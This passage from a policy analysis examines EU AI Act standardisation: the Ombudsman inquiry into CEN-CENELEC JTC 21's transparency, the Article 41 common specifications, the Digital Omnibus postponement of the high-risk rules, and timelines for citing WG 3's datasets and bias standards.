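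Under Article 11 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can also lodge a formal objection if it considers that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The objector must give the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission then consults the relevant committee or other experts. If the Commission has already cited the standard, it can maintain the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Withdrawal removes the basis for the presumption of conformity, although CEN and CENELEC can keep selling the standard.

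Companies, trade unions and civil society groups cannot lodge a formal objection. If a consumer group found that the bias standard did not cover a form of discrimination, it would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

The Commission disclosed much of this information about its assessment because Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. The organisation sought access to the experts' affiliations and working documents, and wanted consultants in the working groups to declare their interests and name their clients.

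The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produced it. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that this seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law, under which the Commission must monitor the work in detail. In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that duty but maintained that the technical content was a matter for CEN and CENELEC.

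The Commission argued that the public's right of access to cited standards, which the Court had recognised in *Public.Resource.Org*, did not cover drafts or minutes because they had no legal effect. It added that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It could not supply the experts' affiliations because the standards bodies' online platform showed only which national organisation had appointed each expert.

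The legal distinction between a draft and a cited standard is sound but does not fully answer the complaint. The public can influence a standard only before its text is final, when the working documents are confidential. The Commission relied on JTC 21's voluntary survey to deny that industry dominates, and the lack of data on affiliations weakens that denial.

The Commission was more persuasive on conflicts of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict. The Commission objected that such rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of technical knowledge. That objection does not apply to publishing the affiliations of experts, which would show whom they work for without excluding anyone from industry.

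The Commission pointed to consumer representatives in every JTC 21 working group, including WG 3, as evidence of wider participation. It also funds several of the organisations involved. Its annual grants for all standardisation work average €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC.

In a letter dated 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

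In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and subjected standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. She also noted its efforts to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

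By then, the Commission had proposed a regulation to replace Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, the proposal includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so for now WG 3 works under the existing confidentiality rules.

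## Late standards, common specifications and the new deadlines

EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard with a recorded citation, and it covers none of WG 3's subjects. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to fill such gaps by writing its own technical requirements, known as common specifications. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council instead postponed the high-risk rules.

### How Article 41 works

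The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend Article 41, so the wording on the European Commission's AI Act website is still current. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 41 is in Section 5. The Commission can therefore adopt common specifications before providers have to meet the requirements those specifications cover.

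The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and at least one of four failures must have occurred:

- No European standards body accepted the request.
- The standards bodies missed the deadline.
- The standards insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

There must also be no reference in the Official Journal to a harmonised standard that covers the requirements, and no prospect of one "within a reasonable period", which the Act does not define.

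For high-risk systems, common specifications can cover only the requirements in Section 2, which include data governance, logging, accuracy and robustness. All of WG 3's subjects are in Section 2, but quality management is in Section 3, under Article 17. If the national members had never approved EN 18286, the quality management standard, the Commission could not have replaced it with common specifications under Article 41.

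Before preparing common specifications, the Commission must tell the EU's standardisation committee, which consists of national representatives, that it considers the conditions for them met. While drafting, it must consult the Act's advisory forum, a group of outside stakeholders in which CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats. Member state representatives then vote under the EU's "examination procedure". A favourable opinion needs 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population, the same percentages as in CEN, but EU rules also require at least four countries to oppose a text to block it. Germany, France and Italy could defeat a standard in CEN's EEA count, but would need a fourth country to block common specifications.

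Systems that follow common specifications are presumed to conform only with the requirements those specifications cover, as with cited standards. Under Article 41(5), a provider that does not follow the common specifications must "duly justify" that its solution meets the requirements to at least an equivalent level. Article 40 contains no such duty for harmonised standards. If common specifications prescribed a way to measure whether training data represent older job applicants, a recruitment software company could use a different measure, but would have to show that it protected those applicants at least as well.

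When the Commission cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal the common specifications, or the parts of them, that cover the same requirements. Article 41 provides no transition period, so a company might have to revise its documentation soon after completing it. A member state that finds common specifications inadequate can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission may amend them. The article gives the European Parliament no similar role, although the Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard.

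### Testing the conditions on the datasets standard

WG 4 is responsible for the standards on accuracy and robustness, which would otherwise be an obvious test case. WG 3's datasets standard, prEN 18284, concerns Article 10 and was still under development in July 2026.

| Condition | Position of prEN 18284 in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No standards body accepted the request | Not met. JTC 21 is working on the standard under M/613 |
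| The standards bodies missed the deadline | Met. The deadline was August 2026 |
| The standard insufficiently addresses fundamental rights | Too early to judge without a finished text |
| The standard does not comply with the request | Too early to judge without a finished text |
| No cited standard covers the requirement | Met. EN 18286 does not cover Article 10 |
| No citation is likely within a reasonable period | Uncertain |

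The missed deadline alone satisfies the first part of the test. Even if a public enquiry had opened on 1 July, its twelve weeks would have run until late September.

The fifth condition could cause a dispute later, because Article 41 refers to standards covering "the requirements" in Section 2 without saying whether a standard on one requirement prevents common specifications on another. If the Commission cited a logging standard first, it could probably still write common specifications on datasets. The repeal rule applies only to the parts of common specifications that cover the same requirements as the cited standard, and that limit would make little sense if a single citation ruled out common specifications on every subject.

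The result therefore depends on what counts as a "reasonable period". On one reading, only the progress of the draft matters. If WG 3 were close to opening an enquiry, a citation in about a year might seem reasonable by the normal standards of the process. On another reading, what matters is whether the standard will arrive before providers need it. This fits the purpose of common specifications better, and under a recital of the Omnibus the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time". But what counts as reasonable could then differ between products, because the new rules start on different dates. A citation in March 2028 would be too late for recruitment software but early enough for an AI component in a medical device.

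The case for common specifications is stronger for accuracy, because DIN dates the start of WG 4's new accuracy project to August 2026, the same month the finished standard is due.

### The Commission's position

In April 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards were late. By October, officials had decided against common specifications for the time being, telling EU lawmakers that they lacked the time and resources, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. The Commission then planned non-binding guidelines as a transitional measure, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which relied on documents seen by the news outlet Euractiv.

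The European Commission confirmed this approach in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. It said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It added that any alternative had to be available by the time the legal obligations applied. The Commission would reconsider common specifications if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards it found unsatisfactory, but it made no similar commitment for unfinished standards, which are the more immediate problem for WG 3.

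There is no public record of a later change in this position. The Omnibus gave the Commission more time, but much of it has already passed. In October 2025, the high-risk rules were due to apply in about nine and a half months, a period officials considered too short. As of December 2026, the first of these rules are due to apply in about twelve months.

### Arguments for and against common specifications

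The main argument for common specifications is legal certainty. CADE reported that some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act because companies could not comply without clear technical benchmarks. Common specifications would also address that complaint. Guidance would address it only partly, because it can explain what the Commission expects but creates no presumption of conformity.

Public accountability is another argument for common specifications. Corporate Europe Observatory objected to private bodies drafting rules with legal effect behind closed doors. It wanted that process reformed and did not ask for common specifications, but they would answer some of its concerns. A public institution would adopt the text after a vote by member states, and anyone could read it free of charge in the Official Journal. The drafting might not be more open, however, because Article 41 requires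 consultation of the advisory forum but no public enquiry.

The Commission itself argues against common specifications on the grounds that standardisation produces specifications that reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and "societal players". This argument has some force for WG 3's subjects, because the group's convenor had trouble finding enough experts on dataset governance and the Commission would need people with the same knowledge. Commission officials have reviewed the JTC 21 drafts, but reviewing a test method takes less work than designing one.

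The Commission could save time by basing its common specifications on WG 3's drafts. It would probably need CEN and CENELEC's agreement, because experts assign them the copyright exploitation rights in their contributions. Without that agreement, two groups would be writing on the same subject, and the Commission would have to repeal its specifications once it cited the standard. This duplication would be easier to justify when the standard is years away than when it is about to enter public enquiry.

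### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and biometrics. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I.

FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches* describes the Commission's November 2025 proposal to tie these dates to the availability of standards and other support, subject to final dates. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission decided that adequate support was available, and to AI in regulated products twelve months after that decision. If the decision came too late or not at all, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

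The Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept the final dates as fixed deadlines. The regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
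| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the proposal, a company might have had only six months' notice of its obligations, and the start date would have depended on the Commission's judgement. The fixed dates let companies plan, but the rules will apply even if the Commission has cited no WG 3 standards.

The Omnibus also added a paragraph to Article 40(2) requiring the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and EU product legislation together. A recital says these should build on standards already cited under each law. A joint document for medical devices could therefore draw on prEN 18284 only after the Commission had cited it.

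The new paragraph also affects the dispute over EN 18286. It refers to a presumption of conformity with requirements or obligations in Sections 2 and 3, and Section 3 includes Article 17. This supports the view that a cited quality management standard can create a presumption, although the legislators left the narrower wording of Article 40(1) unchanged.

The Omnibus moves machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until machinery has its own AI standards or common specifications, manufacturers can rely on those under the AI Act. A cited WG 3 standard could therefore be useful for machinery too.

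The postponement can be criticised for providing only more time. The Omnibus does not give JTC 21 more experts, define the "reasonable period" in Article 41 or require the Commission to adopt common specifications if standards remain late. Work on the additional request under Article 40(2) may even divert experts from the existing drafts. The new provision on resources for the AI Office concerns enforcement, not the writing of technical specifications. WG 3 did need more time, however, because its datasets and bias drafts had not reached public enquiry in July 2026. Under the original timetable, the rules would have applied without them.

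### Compliance without a cited standard

A provider must still meet the Act's requirements when no cited standard is available. For Article 10, the recruitment software company could compare the ages of people in its training data with those of likely applicants, correct any serious imbalance and test the rankings for different age groups. Its technical documentation would have to explain these choices. An uncited standard could help the company show compliance but would not give it a presumption of conformity.

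The company can assess its own product in either case, because Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for recruitment and most other Annex III uses, whether or not standards exist. For biometric systems, Article 43(1) allows self-assessment only if the provider applies harmonised standards or common specifications, and the Omnibus did not amend that rule. Without them, the provider needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity.

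Suppose a company sells software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces. It could follow EN 18286 in full and still need a notified body, because no cited standard covers its training data or accuracy. If the Commission later cited the necessary standards but restricted one of them, the company would need a notified body to assess the restricted part. The notified body would have no cited standard to work from either, so two notified bodies might expect different tests for similar software.

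The amended Article 43(3) creates a similar problem for some regulated products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. If even one standard is missing, such as the one on datasets, the manufacturer cannot use this option. Common specifications could fill the gap, but Commission guidance would not.

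A company that puts a type and model of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company waiting for standards therefore has an incentive to release its product early, though the benefit may not last long for software that changes often.

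### The last date for opening a public enquiry

The case of EN 18286 allows a rough estimate of whether WG 3's standards can be ready in time. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* dates the start of its enquiry to 30 October 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its citation to 14 October 2026. The interval was 349 days:

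- 84 days for the public enquiry
- 140 days from the end of the enquiry to the end of the formal vote
- 125 days from the end of the vote to citation

The rules start to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, and 349 days before that is 18 December 2026. A draft that moves at the same pace must enter enquiry by then for the Commission to cite it in time.

A draft could move faster under the October 2025 measures. If skipping the formal vote removed the whole middle stage and the other stages took as long as before, the process would take 209 days.

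| Route | Latest start for citation by 2 December 2027 | Latest start for citation by 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Same pace as EN 18286, 349 days | 18 December 2026 | 19 August 2027 |
| No formal vote, 209 days | 7 May 2027 | 6 January 2028 |

These dates are optimistic because they leave providers no time to apply the standard. A company that needed six months to do so would require a citation by 2 June 2027. At the pace of EN 18286, the enquiry would have had to open by 18 June 2026, three days after WG 3's target for submitting its datasets and bias drafts to the Commission. This calculation also leaves out the time needed for drafting and for the Commission's assessment before the enquiry.

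EN 18286 is a single case, and it failed its enquiry vote. A technical draft with fewer comments might need less than 140 days between the enquiry and the end of the formal vote. But a fault in a test method could take longer to correct than unclear wording in a management standard.

WG 4's transparency standard may be close to the cut-off. DIN lists a draft of prEN 18229-2 dated January 2027, which suggests its enquiry will open around the turn of the year. DIN has no comparable entry for WG 3's drafts on datasets or bias.

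### The expiry of M/613

Even a draft that met the December cut-off would be unfinished when the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. Its enquiry would close on 12 March and, if it moved at the same pace as EN 18286, its formal vote would end on 30 July.

After the standardisation request expired, CEN and CENELEC could continue drafting and publish an ordinary European standard, but the Commission would have no clear basis for citing it in the Official Journal.

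To avoid this, the Commission could extend or replace M/613. Either step would need a vote in the EU's standardisation committee. The Commission replaced M/593 nine months after CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, but fewer than three months now remain. An extension should be quicker, because the Commission would not have to rewrite the technical requirements to match a new law.

The choice would also affect whether the Commission could adopt common specifications under Article 41. If it let M/613 expire, it would be hard to argue that a citation was still likely within a reasonable period, and the conditions for doing so on datasets would probably be met. If it set a new deadline, CEN and CENELEC could argue that they were no longer late. The missed deadline of August 2026 would still support the Commission's case, but a recent extension would make it harder to claim that no standard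 was coming.
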